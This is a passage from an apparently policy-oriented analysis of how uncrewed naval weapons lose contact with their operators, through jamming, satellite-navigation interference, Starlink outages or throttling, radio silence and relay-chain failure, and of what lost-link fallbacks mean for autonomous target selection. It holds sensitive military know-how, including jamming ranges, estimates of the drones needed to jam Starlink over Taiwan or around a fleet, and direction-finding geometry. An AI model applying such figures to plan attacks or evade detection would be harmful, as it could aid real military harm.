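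A powerful enough jammer can overcome much of this protection. A specialist told Euromaidan Press (2025) that a radio signal stronger than the jammer's can still get through, but a warship is well placed to transmit the stronger signal. Watling and Sylvia note that ships and aircraft have power, antennas and lines of sight that armies struggle to match. If the ship radiated 1,000 times more power than the operator, the jamming distance with both protections would grow from 1.4 kilometres to 44, which is beyond the ship's horizon for a low-flying weapon. A good military link might therefore keep working almost until impact against a weak jammer, but fail as soon as the weapon crosses the horizon against a strong one. The power of naval jammers and the resistance of military data links are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot say which outcome is more likely in a war with China.

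### China's aircraft, ships and islands

China takes electronic warfare seriously on land as well as at sea. Cranny-Evans (2022), in *The China Military Report*, found that Chinese ground forces regard electronic warfare as critical to modern combat, both for shaping the battlefield and for protecting their own troops. The US Department of Defense says in its annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military that Chinese units regularly practise jamming communications, radar and GPS.

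China's best-documented mobile jammers are aircraft. In January 2022 Taiwan's defence ministry reported two kinds near the island within days of each other. One was a version of the Y-9 transport that the ministry listed as a communications countermeasures aircraft, which makes it the more obvious threat to data links. The other was the J-16D, a fighter with jamming pods that is probably meant mainly for use against air-defence radars. China displayed the J-15D, a comparable aircraft for its carriers, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. A carrier could take J-15Ds far beyond the range of fighters based on the mainland, but only a few of them would be in the air at any time.

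Much less is public about jamming from ships. China's large destroyers carry jammers, but warship jammers are generally designed to confuse radars and the seekers of incoming missiles. Those often work at higher frequencies than drone data links, so a jammer that is powerful against radars may be weak against links. An attacker would still be unwise to rely on this weakness, since China could add suitable transmitters to existing masts without much trouble.

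The US Department of Defense reports that China has had military jamming equipment on its outposts in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, since early 2018. American officials identified two of the sites as Fiery Cross Reef and Mischief Reef, which is about 240 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan. With a 30-metre mast, such a jammer could reach a weapon flying at 5 metres only within 32 kilometres, but it could reach an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 435 kilometres away. The outposts therefore threaten aircraft that control weapons or relay signals to them more than they threaten low-flying weapons. The outposts are also well over 1,000 kilometres from Taiwan.

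For jamming, the Taiwan Strait resembles Ukraine more than the open ocean. A jammer on a 400-metre hill on the Chinese side could reach a low-flying weapon 92 kilometres away, more than two-thirds of the way across at the narrowest point. China could also put jammers on trucks along the coast, on aircraft overhead and on ships in the landing force. Defenders should expect persistent jamming there. East of Taiwan, China would have to carry every jammer on ships or aircraft, and the jamming would be concentrated around them.

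### Jamming satellite navigation

Jamming a data link blocks signals from the operator to the weapon, while jamming satellite navigation keeps the weapon from using satellite signals to find its position. Either can happen without the other, so reports of "GPS jamming at sea" are not evidence that anyone cut a link to an operator.

The Excalibur artillery shell shows the difference between jamming navigation and jamming communications, because it has no operator to lose contact with. It steers by GPS to coordinates that the crew enters before firing. When Ukraine first used it, 70 per cent of rounds hit their targets, according to Watling and Sylvia, but by August 2023 Russian electronic warfare had cut that to 6 per cent. The Kyiv Independent describes similar trouble with American guided bombs and rockets from April 2023, and treats the jamming of drone communications as a separate problem.

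Navigation signals are easy to jam because they come from far away. A GPS satellite is about 20,200 kilometres up and radiates the equivalent of roughly 500 watts towards the Earth. By the formula above, the signal reaching a ship from a 10-watt jammer 100 kilometres away would be about 800 times stronger than the satellite's, if the jammer was high enough to have a line of sight. The coding of the satellite signal lets receivers tolerate a good deal of interference, but a jammer can raise its power far more easily than a satellite can. An attacker can also spoof the signal by sending a false one that makes the receiver calculate the wrong position.

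Ships often experience interference with satellite navigation. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted interference with nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf. Many appeared in impossible places on the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz that month, though the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the accident to a navigational misjudgement. A month earlier, the container ship MSC Antonia had run aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea, and analysts suspected interference because its reported positions had jumped beforehand. These incidents happened in narrow seas, where a transmitter on land can reach the shipping lanes, so they provide little evidence about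 jamming in mid-ocean.

The best public hint of the same thing in the western Pacific is a March 2023 warning from the international federation of airline pilots. It said that warships in areas including the South China Sea and the Philippine Sea had been radioing passing aircraft, and that it had reason to suspect interference with satellite navigation as well. The federation did not name the navy or publish measurements. If the suspicion is right, it is evidence of jamming near individual ships, as the two formulas predict, but not across the sea between them.

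Weapons have better defences against satellite-navigation jamming than most merchant ships. The Kyiv School of Economics reports that Ukraine's heavy bomber drones carry satellite receivers with antennas that can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. These antennas are well suited to the sea, because the satellites are overhead and a ship's jammer is near the horizon. A weapon can also fall back on inertial navigation, which calculates position from the weapon's own measured movements. An aircraft-grade system drifts by about one nautical mile an hour. After 500 kilometres, a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would be off by about 1 kilometre, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour by about 5.

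The two kinds of jamming can still compound each other. Frequency-hopping radios have to change channel at exactly the same moment, and many take their time from navigation satellites. Watling and Sylvia warn that interference with those signals can put the radios out of sync and break a link that nobody has jammed directly. A radio with a good internal clock can stay in sync for a while without the satellites, but a cheap one may lose sync during a long flight over the ocean.

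## Satellite links and what a weapon does when they fail

A satellite can have line of sight to both a low-flying weapon and a ground station hundreds of kilometres away, so it removes the main geometric limit on radio control at sea. The best-known example is Starlink, SpaceX's network of nearly 10,000 satellites in low orbit. If such a network keeps working during a war, a person can keep choosing a weapon's targets at almost any distance.

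### Ukraine's sea drones

The strongest evidence that this works against ships comes from the Black Sea. In CSIS's *Maritime Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* (2025), a panel transcript, Rear Admiral Mattis says Ukraine sank three Russian naval vessels with uncrewed boats within six weeks in early 2024. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst on the same panel, says the boats attack in groups but are not true swarms, because people control all of them remotely.

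Pettyjohn does not name the link, but few kinds could cover the distances involved. A boat's antenna is only a metre or two above the water, so a direct radio link from a 100-metre hill would reach less than 50 kilometres. A Ukrainian boat that washed up near Sevastopol in September 2022 carried what looked like a Starlink antenna.

The attacks have since reached further. *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* (Altman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ukrainian sea drones struck the port of Sochi, more than 700 kilometres from Odesa, for the first time. UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea* counts five Russian military-linked vessels hit in 12 days, from the Baltic to the Mediterranean. These reports are good evidence of how far the attacks reach, but they offer little evidence of how the crews controlled each boat.

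Russia appears to depend on the same network. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine eliminates Russian unmanned boats powered by Starlink, official says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says several Russian drone boats that Ukraine destroyed in June carried Starlink because Russia has no other long-range control system. SpaceX had disconnected Russia's unregistered terminals in February by allowing only listed ones to work in Ukraine, so if he is right, Russia had found a way around the list.

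Mattis stresses air power, not jamming, as the countermeasure. He says the boats' chances of surviving the trip to Novorossiysk or the Kerch Strait fell by a factor of 10 between January and July 2024, as Russia sent out more fighters and helicopters. He thinks such boats would suit the Taiwan Strait but probably not the Philippine Sea, because that sea is so large and has no land nearby.

### Attack drones in the Iran war

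There is less evidence from the 2026 Iran war. US forces first used the LUCAS drone in combat on 28 February, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). LUCAS costs about $35,000 and is modelled on Iran's Shahed. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026) reports further launches in April, but the "hundreds" in its title includes uncrewed craft in every role.

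Whether operators steered the LUCAS drone by Starlink over Iran is unconfirmed. The Reuters article *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (Deccan Herald) cites two sources saying developers had paired the drone with Viasat's satellite system and with Starlink or its military version, Starshield. Reuters could not determine which connection US forces used in the war. *US Deploys LUCAS Drone That Looks Like Copy of Iran’s Shahed-136* (Kyiv Post) says that official photographs show panels resembling Starlink terminals, but that Washington has not disclosed what they are.

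Even a confirmed satellite link would be limited evidence about attacks on ships, because the opening strikes targeted command centres, air defences, launch sites and airfields. Most of these stay in one place, and a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without an operator.

### Failures without an enemy

Satellite links have also failed when nobody was attacking them. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters article based partly on internal US Navy documents, describes a test off California in August 2025 in which a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed boats bobbing in the water and halted operations for almost an hour. The Navy was developing the boats for a possible conflict with China. In the weeks before, intermittent connection problems had disrupted another series of tests.

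In April 2025, the Navy tested several boats and flying drones together, and Starlink could not provide a solid connection because controlling so many vehicles used too much data. The Navy's safety report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

The April problem may matter more in a war, because it gets worse as an attack gets bigger. Mattis attributes the 2024 sinkings to the number of boats Ukraine sent, and says earlier attacks failed because it sent too few. One remedy is more autonomous navigation. A boat that steers itself needs fewer commands, and it could send still pictures of possible targets instead of continuous video, leaving the operator to choose which ship to attack.

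Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. His view is reasonable for an hour-long outage, but a supplier can also withhold the service for much longer.

On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine stopped working at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* describes drones that lost their connection and drifted until they crashed. The limit eased in late October but returned over Russian-occupied areas in early November. Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, admitted ordering the restriction, but Mint reports that he denied having any control over Starshield.

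Some of the damage was modest. Cybernews cites an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War that Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones fell only from 77 to about 74 per cent in the first ten days. But Ukraine was using Starshield on its middle-strike drones, which had carried AI guidance on a large scale since the spring. Some of Ukraine's drones evidently still needed the link despite the spread of onboard software.

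At sea, the same speed limit would leave most boats connected but cut off a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour.

### Jamming Starlink over Taiwan

An enemy can jam either the uplink, which carries signals from a user to the satellite, or the downlink, which carries them from the satellite to the user. According to CSIS's *Satellite Jamming*, jamming the uplink takes more power but can degrade the signal for everyone using that satellite. A downlink jammer affects only terminals whose antennas have the jammer in their field of view.

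An upward-pointing satellite antenna helps a weapon attacking a ship. The ship's jammer is much closer than any satellite, which gives it a large advantage in strength because signals weaken with the square of distance. But the antenna is most sensitive overhead, where a downlink jammer would work best, and least sensitive near the horizon, where the ship is. A jammer strong enough to cut a direct link on the final approach might therefore fail against a satellite link.

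*Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by four Chinese researchers, modelled that arrangement, using real orbital data to calculate how much ground a grid of jammers would cover. According to *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*, a South China Morning Post article republished by Pearls and Irritations, the simulation covered 12 hours over eastern China, with jammers flying at an altitude of 20 kilometres and spaced 5 to 9 kilometres apart. In the best case, jammers 7 kilometres apart, transmitting about 400 watts each through a narrow beam, each suppressed Starlink over an average of 38.5 square kilometres.

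Taiwan covers about 36,000 square kilometres, so if each jammer covers 38.5 square kilometres, 935 are needed. A cheaper version, with half the power and 5-kilometre spacing, would need about 2,000. Neither number accounts for spares, mountains that block the jamming or future improvements to Starlink. The figure of 935 is also correct only if the jammed areas fit together without gaps. At a spacing of 7 kilometres, each jammer has 49 square kilometres to cover, which suggests that about a fifth of the ground would still have service.

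The researchers acknowledged that they lacked measurements of how Starlink terminals receive signals from different directions, so the true number could be higher or lower. The Maritime Executive's *Study Starlink could be jammed using hundreds of drone aircraft* notes that the method requires air superiority, and that covering the straits on either side of Taiwan would take even more aircraft.

In the best case, jamming the whole Philippine Sea would take about 130,000 drones, which is wildly impractical, but jamming a circle 30 kilometres in radius around a fleet would take only about 75. The drones would have to keep up with the fleet and stay in the air for days, but a large navy could plausibly attempt it.

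By early 2025, Russia had become increasingly successful at blocking Ukraine's use of Starlink, according to the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation whose findings appear in Breaking Defense's *Counterspace capabilities advancing around the globe* (2025). The foundation cited press reports of Kalinka, a Russian system built specifically to counter Starlink. Musk's claim, quoted by Cybernews, that Starlink "cannot be jammed or blown up" is therefore too strong.

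### How much of the network fails, and for how long

Jamming is one form of counterspace attack, along with cyber and physical attacks on satellites, their signals or their ground stations. How long a weapon would be out of contact depends on how much of the network the attack disables. The durations below are rough estimates.

| What fails | Possible cause | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Service within tens of kilometres | Jammers on or above a fleet | About 2 minutes for a missile crossing 30 km, half an hour for a fast boat |
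| Service across a region | Massed jammers or false navigation signals | Hours or days, until the defender destroys the jammers or updates the terminals |
| Service across a region | The supplier's decision | Weeks or longer |
| The whole constellation | Technical fault or cyberattack | An hour to several weeks |
| The whole constellation | Nuclear explosion in orbit | Months or years |

Only non-destructive counterspace weapons are in use in active conflicts, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which covers 13 countries. Regional disruption can be brief. During protests in January 2026, Iran transmitted false GPS signals so that Starlink terminals could not determine their location. Victoria Samson, an editor of the foundation's report, says in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that this took Starlink offline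 for Iranian citizens, but a fix came "pretty quickly".

Cyberattacks are common, but it is hard to estimate how long they interrupt communications. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) cites a count of 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine up to March 2025. That figure does not show how many interrupted a military link.

China could do more than Iran to disrupt satellite links. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) says China has an operational missile for attacking satellites in low orbit and regularly exercises with jammers against satellite communications. It says China may also be developing jammers against the protected high-frequency satellites that the US military reserves for its most important messages. A force with only a few large communications satellites would have good reason to worry about both missiles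 and jammers.

Missiles are poorly suited to destroying Starlink. Even if China fired 500 and every one destroyed a satellite, about 95 per cent of the network would remain. The debris would also threaten China's own satellites, including the 368 it had launched by June 2026 for two rival networks. A nuclear explosion could do far more damage, and the Space Force says Russia is developing a satellite to carry such a weapon. But the explosion would endanger every country's satellites, including Russia's and China's. On an ordinary day of a Pacific war, a commander is much more likely to face local jamming around important ships than either kind of attack.

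### What a vehicle does on a lost link

A lost link means an uncrewed system no longer receives its operator's commands. What the vehicle does next depends on instructions people gave it in advance.

| Response | Example | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A boat cuts its engine and drifts | Nobody; there is no attack |
| Return | A drone flies back to its launch point | Nobody; there is no attack |
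| Wait | A drone circles until contact resumes | The operator, if contact resumes |
| Continue to a fixed point | A drone flies to coordinates set before launch | The person who set the coordinates |
| Pursue the chosen target | A drone keeps tracking the ship its pilot locked onto | The pilot |
| Select a new target | A boat searches an area and attacks a ship that fits a description | The software |

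Only the last response is autonomous target selection, though the others can involve a lot of software. For example, a boat that returns through a busy strait has to avoid other vessels and navigate without satellite positioning, which may be harder than recognising a warship, but it never decides what to attack.

Pursuit is the response most easily confused with selection. Suppose a pilot locks onto a destroyer, the link drops, and the drone hits a similar ship nearby because its software mixed the two up. The drone has reacquired the wrong ship by mistake. If its instructions allowed it to attack any destroyer once it had lost the first, it has selected a new target. The damage may be identical, but in the second case somebody authorised the software to choose.

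Designers can also combine responses, for example by having a boat wait for 20 minutes and then return. Choosing how long to wait is difficult because the vehicle's systems often cannot identify why it lost contact. A receiver may detect strong jamming, but an outage and a supplier's cut-off can look the same from on board. During the Starshield restrictions, connections to slower drones dropped for 10 to 20 seconds while the aircraft flew on, according to UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026). A drone programmed to return after five seconds without a connection would have abandoned its mission unnecessarily.

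A short timer is far more dangerous if the weapon starts selecting targets when time runs out. If the two dozen boats off California had been armed and programmed to choose targets after ten minutes without contact, a fault in a commercial network would have set them searching for ships to attack. US policy rules out this fallback for semi-autonomous weapons.

Fast weapons have fewer options. A boat can drift for an hour and a slow drone can circle, but a cruise missile has to keep flying and has limited fuel. If it loses contact before anyone has chosen a ship, it can select one itself or crash harmlessly into the sea. Crashing wastes an expensive missile and may let the enemy ship escape, but it is always an available option.

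## Radio silence as a choice

A navy may stop using its own data links even when nobody is jamming them, because an enemy can detect a transmission and trace it to its source. This radio silence can cover a whole voyage and last for days, while jamming is strongest near the opponent's ships. Silence is voluntary, though, and a commander can break it for a second or two to ask or answer a question, so it is a weaker reason to build autonomous weapons than its extent and duration suggest.

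### How a transmission gives away its sender

An enemy does not need to decode a signal to find out where it came from. A direction finder compares the signal at several antennas and works out the bearing, the direction from which it arrived. Every bearing has some error, which matters more the further away the transmitter is:

**e = R × tan δ**

Here R is the distance to the transmitter, δ is the error in the bearing, and e is the resulting cross-range (sideways) error. With a one-degree bearing error at 200 kilometres, e is 200 × 0.0175, or about 3.5 kilometres to either side.

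One bearing doesn't give the distance to the transmitter. A receiver at another location can supply a second bearing, and the transmitter should be near the point where the two lines cross. The table assumes that both receivers are 200 kilometres from the transmitter and that each bearing is off by up to one degree.

| Distance between receivers | Angle at which the bearings cross | Length of the area where the transmitter may be |
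|---|---|---|
| 283 km | 90° | 10 km |
| 104 km | 30° | 27 km |
| 35 km | 10° | 83 km |

Receivers that are close together therefore measure direction well but distance poorly. At 200 kilometres, the receivers would also have to be on aircraft, because ships would be beyond the radio horizon. If the transmitting antenna is on a 30-metre mast, the aircraft must fly at about 1,900 metres or higher.

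A single aircraft can take both bearings by flying from one position to the other. At 800 kilometres an hour, it covers 104 kilometres in about eight minutes, so it can locate a slow boat that streams video for ten minutes but not one that transmits for a second.

Satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond difference in arrival time means a 300-metre difference in distance. Companies already sell ship locations derived from radio emissions. One of them, Unseenlabs, had 17 satellites for this purpose in November 2025, according to Sensors and Systems' *New Satellites Launching to Enhance Maritime Visibility* (2025). Critical Comms' *Space-based RF detection reports hidden vessel activity in disputed waters* (2026) describes the company's claim that it followed a Chinese coast guard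 ship near the Spratly Islands for 45 minutes after the ship's AIS signal disappeared. The ship was still emitting other signals, so the case shows that switching off AIS is not enough to avoid detection, but it provides little evidence about a ship that switches off every transmitter.

On land, armies have long used such bearings to aim weapons. TRADOC's *Battlefield Survival and Radioelectronic Combat* (1983), a US Army handbook, warned that the enemy combined direction finding with suppressive fire and jamming. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Soviet equipment could often locate ground radars to within 50 to 200 metres, more precisely than radios. To stay hidden, a ship therefore has to limit its use of radar as well as its data links.

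### Emission control in practice

Navies call this emission control. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association for naval professionals, compares it to a dimmer switch. At the strictest setting, a fleet turns off every radar, radio, navigation beacon and satellite terminal. A looser setting allows the navigation radars and bridge radios that merchant ships also use, so a warship blends in with the traffic. Or one ship can run its radar and pass what it detects to the others. Once a battle is fully under way, the fleet can transmit freely because the enemy already knows where it is.

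The Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 crossed the Pacific in radio silence, and some American intelligence officers were convinced that the carriers were still in home waters. The US Navy later tested similar methods. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Angevine describes the Haystack exercises of 1957, in which American carriers in the Mediterranean scattered, mingled with merchant ships and limited their transmissions. The Navy had expected a carrier there to survive less than two hours at the start of a nuclear war. With one exception, the carriers in the three main exercises lasted at least eight hours.

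A single navigation beacon could undo much of this. In the April exercise, the carrier Lake Champlain used one to guide its aircraft at night. An opposing aircraft picked up the signal soon after the exercise began, and the attackers then tracked the carrier almost continuously.

Between 1969 and 1972, the Uptide experiments tested similar tactics against submarines in the Pacific. When the carrier's group used conventional tactics, the submarines made 19 simulated missile attacks in 144 hours. Against the new tactics they made 14 in nearly 650 hours, about a sixth of the earlier rate. Radio silence does not explain the whole improvement, because the ships also spread out, ran quietly and used decoys that imitated the noise of a carrier.

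Radio silence slowed communication. In one Uptide exercise, messages of immediate importance to operations took between 10 and 318 minutes to arrive, and even those with the highest priority took up to an hour. According to Angevine, the fleets coped by planning movements well in advance, dropping written messages from helicopters and leaving more decisions to individual captains.

People can plan an uncrewed vessel's route in advance, but any decision they would have left to a captain has to wait for an order or be made by the software.

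### What silence demands of an uncrewed vessel

Uncrewed boats often send a great deal of data. During a June 2026 exercise in the Philippines, American soldiers used a group of them to watch the waters around a supply ship. The boats navigated by themselves but sent information ashore in near real time, according to the U.S. Department of War's *USV Swarm Demonstrates Maritime Security Capabilities During Exercise Salaknib 26*. Strict emission control would stop that flow and prevent the boats from using radar, since radar works by transmitting, as Ocean News' *All Eyes on the Water* points out.

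Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*, quote the US Navy's requirements for a new family of medium uncrewed surface vessels. On command, a vessel must stop all radio emissions and continue to operate autonomously, using sensors that emit nothing. It must also follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and stay inside or outside zones that people define.

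The Navy would also like a vessel to carry out five days of planned manoeuvres without a link, though it does not require this. At the required speed of 25 knots, a vessel would cover the minimum range of 2,500 nautical miles in 100 hours, so five days would be long enough to complete the entire voyage without a link.

The Navy's interest in silent operation predates the current programme. The Navy sought passive sensors in a notice called *Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2023), and Naval News' *U.S. Navy Sets Sights on Fleet-Wide Family of Unmanned Ships* (2025) lists manoeuvring without radio emissions among the previous programme's critical attributes. It is less certain that the technology is ready. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says Congress spent several years questioning the technology's maturity in earlier programmes, and the seven companies that the U.S. Navy (2026) selected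 in May still had to prove their designs at sea.

These demands all concern navigation and sensing, and none of the requirements that Trevithick and Altman quote involves a vessel selecting a target. This is only modest evidence about how the Navy will use the vessels in combat, because the Navy has kept their specific missions secret. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that an American carrier group deployed with an uncrewed vessel in October 2026, but the Navy did not disclose what the vessel carried.

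Defense-Aerospace's *Solicitation Calls for Scalable USVs Ready for Mass Production in 18 Months* argues that a shore station running several boats under emission control needs software that can reliably classify other vessels. A navy could then use the same ability to select targets, as with the software that recognises trucks in Ukraine.

### Listening without answering

A weapon can keep radio silence and still receive orders, because a receiver emits almost nothing an enemy could detect. Submarines have worked this way for decades, picking up broadcasts from shore without replying. An enemy may be able to locate the transmitting station, but if the station is on land, the enemy probably already knows where it is. The signal also covers such a wide area that it does not reveal who is listening.

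A broadcast can give a weapon a new destination, an updated target position or an order to abort. The Navy wants its uncrewed vessels to have an emergency stop that shuts down the engines on an operator's command. In principle the stop could work during radio silence, because the vessel only has to receive the command.

The person who sends an abort order cannot know whether it arrived unless the weapon transmits a reply, so it matters a great deal what the weapon does when it receives no order. Enemy jamming makes the attack harder to stop if the weapon is set to attack unless it receives an abort, but prevents the attack if the weapon must first receive permission. A commander who expects jamming therefore has a military reason to prefer the first rule, although it is more dangerous if the target is a hospital ship. Under either rule, the weapon must be able to check that an order is genuine,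 because an enemy could broadcast false ones.

Confirming a target is harder than aborting an attack. If only the weapon can see the ship, it has to transmit a picture or description before a person can check the target. But if a satellite or patrol aircraft can also see the ship, a person can choose the target from that aircraft's or satellite's images and broadcast the ship's position. The weapon may then have to reacquire the ship, but it does not have to transmit.

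### Ways to transmit with less risk

The simplest precaution is to keep transmissions short. A compressed picture of 20 kilobytes takes 1.6 seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second, and a yes or no takes a small fraction of that. Short messages also get through a poor link more reliably. In boat tests by Ahmet Saglam of Old Dominion University and colleagues, packets of up to 100 bytes arrived with negligible loss even beyond 6 miles, while losses among packets of 500 bytes or more grew with distance. Sending the picture in 100-byte packets would take 200 of them.

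A short burst is still detectable. German submarines kept their messages short in the Second World War, but the Allies developed direction finders that displayed a bearing almost at once. Modern digital receivers can measure a bearing in milliseconds if they are monitoring the right frequency at the right time.

Spreading a signal over a wide band makes it weaker at each frequency, until it is hard to distinguish from background noise for a receiver without the code. Spreading a message of 10 kilobits per second over 10 megahertz lowers its strength at each frequency by a factor of about 1,000. By the square law, a simple receiver that could detect the original signal from 200 kilometres would have to come within about 6 kilometres. Spreading video at 2 megabits per second over the same band would lower its strength only by a factor of 5, and the receiver could detect it from about 90 kilometres.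 A receiver that adds up the signal's energy over time could detect both signals from farther away.

A narrow beam keeps most of the signal away from anyone outside it. At 30 gigahertz, a half-metre dish produces a beam about 1.4 degrees wide, which is roughly 5 kilometres across at a distance of 200 kilometres. If the dish points up at a satellite, the beam misses enemy ships. But some of the signal always leaks out sideways, and the dish must stay on target while the boat rolls.

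Lasers produce far narrower beams. One that spreads by a tenth of a milliradian is only 10 metres wide after 100 kilometres, so an enemy would find it very hard to intercept. The U.S. Naval Institute article recommends more research into laser links between ships. But fog and cloud block the beams, and each ship has to know almost exactly where the other is.

### When an attack can wait for an answer

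Suppose an uncrewed boat has been silent for days when its cameras detect what looks like a destroyer 20 kilometres away. It sends one picture by satellite, and an officer ashore approves or forbids the attack. If the exchange takes a minute, a destroyer travelling at 30 knots moves less than a kilometre in that time. The boat navigates and searches on its own, but a person selects the target.

Sending the picture could alert the destroyer's crew. At 40 knots the boat would need about 16 minutes to cover the 20 kilometres, which is enough time for them to prepare if they detect the transmission. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover the same distance in 80 seconds, so a brief exchange would give them much less warning.

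A fleet can also stay silent while its weapons transmit. A ship may stay silent to protect the hundreds of people aboard, but the weapon it launched can send its picture to a headquarters on land without the ship's involvement. The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes that uncrewed ships run their radars and transmit what they find so that crewed ships can stay quiet. Under that plan, emission control would give the uncrewed ships more reason to use their links.

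Waiting does not work if the answer takes too long. At 30 knots, a ship travels about 9 kilometres during the shortest of the Uptide delays and nearly 300 during the longest. Modern satellite links are much faster, but a navy that communicates only at prearranged times, as the U.S. Naval Institute article recommends, could face long delays again. A boat might be able to follow the ship until the next scheduled contact, but a cruise missile would run out of fuel.

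An ambush is another difficult case. If a dozen boats are hiding outside an enemy port, a single picture sent by one of them could start a search that finds the others. If the enemy is also jamming the link, breaking silence may only reveal the boat. The commander then has to choose between authorising the boats in advance to select targets and accepting that some ships will get away. Letting a ship go is a much smaller loss if it is on a routine patrol and will probably return than if it is carrying troops to Taiwan.

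## Relay drones and mesh networks

An operator can reach a weapon beyond the horizon without a satellite if an aircraft, or a chain of them, relays the signal. These relays are the main alternative to weapons that select their own targets, because they let a person choose a ship hundreds of kilometres away. A chain across 1,000 nautical miles of ocean needs few aircraft in theory, but keeping them in the air is hard, and the relay nearest the enemy is the most likely to fail.

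### From a single relay to a mesh

A relay drone helps mainly because it flies high. Dnes.bg's *Нов украински дрон заплашва руската логистика* describes a Ukrainian quadcopter, the Wardog TRN, that carries 3 kilograms of radio equipment and extends the radio horizon to 120 kilometres. Over flat ground or sea, that implies a height of about 850 metres. Height also helps in the last seconds of an attack. *UAVs* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, notes that airborne relays keep FPV drones connected at very low altitude, where obstacles on the ground would otherwise weaken the signal.

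Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* that some relays amplify the signal they receive, while others decode the message and retransmit it. Amplifying also boosts the noise, which builds up from one relay to the next, so decoding suits a long chain better.

In a mesh network, every radio, or node, can pass on traffic for the others. According to Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military*, the software compares possible routes by signal quality, delay and load, and reroutes data if a node stops working. The connection still fails if too few nodes remain or every route is broken. Forwarding traffic for others also increases a node's energy use.

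Spare relays make a long chain much more reliable. Suppose a chain has 13 positions and each relay has a 95 per cent chance of working throughout an attack. With one relay at each position, the chain has only a 51 per cent chance of staying connected (0.95¹³). With two at each position, each able to reach both relays at the next, the chance rises to 97 per cent. These figures assume that relays fail independently, but one fighter patrol could shoot down both relays at a position.

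Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) claims that Russian mesh drones stay connected even when Ukraine shoots down 80 per cent of them. This is plausible in a mass attack on one city, where the surviving drones are close together, but not across an ocean. A navy would have to start with 22 drones at each position in a 13-position chain, or 286 in all, for a 90 per cent chance that the chain survives random losses of 80 per cent.

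### Three relays or thirteen

By the radio-horizon formula, a relay h metres above the sea has line of sight to the surface for 4.12 × √h kilometres in every direction. Each relay therefore adds twice that distance to the chain. The number needed to cover D kilometres, rounded up, is:

**n = D / (2 × 4.12 × √h)**

The table applies this to 1,000 nautical miles, or 1,852 kilometres, with the operator and the weapon both at sea level.

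| Relay height | Horizon | Distance each relay adds | Relays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 71 km | 143 km | 13 |
| 3,000 m | 226 km | 451 km | 5 |
| 6,100 m | 322 km | 644 km | 3 |

Thirteen small drones at 300 metres would reach 1,855 kilometres, leaving only 3 kilometres to spare. If one drone failed, the gap between its neighbours would be 285 kilometres, twice what the horizon allows at that height. Those two could bridge it by climbing to 1,200 metres if their radios were powerful enough.

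### Power, endurance and exposure

The high-altitude chain needs fewer aircraft but stronger radios. A signal that travels 644 kilometres arrives about 20 times weaker than one that travels 143 kilometres, so the relays need about 20 times the power, better antennas or a much lower data rate.

Endurance is a bigger problem for small drones. The Wardog TRN can fly for one hour, so keeping one aloft at each of 13 positions would take at least 312 flights a day, each from a nearby vessel. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, Ukraine's fixed-wing reconnaissance drones typically fly for two to three hours, at cruising speeds of 70 to 110 kilometres an hour. Even at the top of both ranges, a drone could fly only 330 kilometres before running out of power.

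A few small aircraft do much better. The Raybird, which weighs 23 kilograms at take-off, can fly for more than 28 hours. If it cruised at 110 kilometres an hour, it would need almost 17 hours to fly to the middle of the chain and back, leaving 11 hours for relaying. Constant coverage there would take two or three aircraft in rotation. At the far end of the chain, it could relay for about 12 hours but would then lack the fuel to return. Large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper can fly at 6,100 metres for about a day, but they cost tens of millions of dollars each.

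An enemy can also shoot the relays down. The Kyiv School of Economics estimates that by summer 2025 Ukrainian interceptor drones were destroying more than 1,000 Russian reconnaissance and strike drones a month, and Russia had begun to use interceptors too. Relays near a Chinese fleet would be much more exposed than those in mid-ocean, which few enemy weapons could reach. A warship's radar on a 30-metre mast has line of sight to an aircraft up to 344 kilometres away if the aircraft is flying at 6,100 metres, but only up to 94 kilometres away if it is flying at 300 metres. A relay also has to transmit to work, which makes it easier to find.

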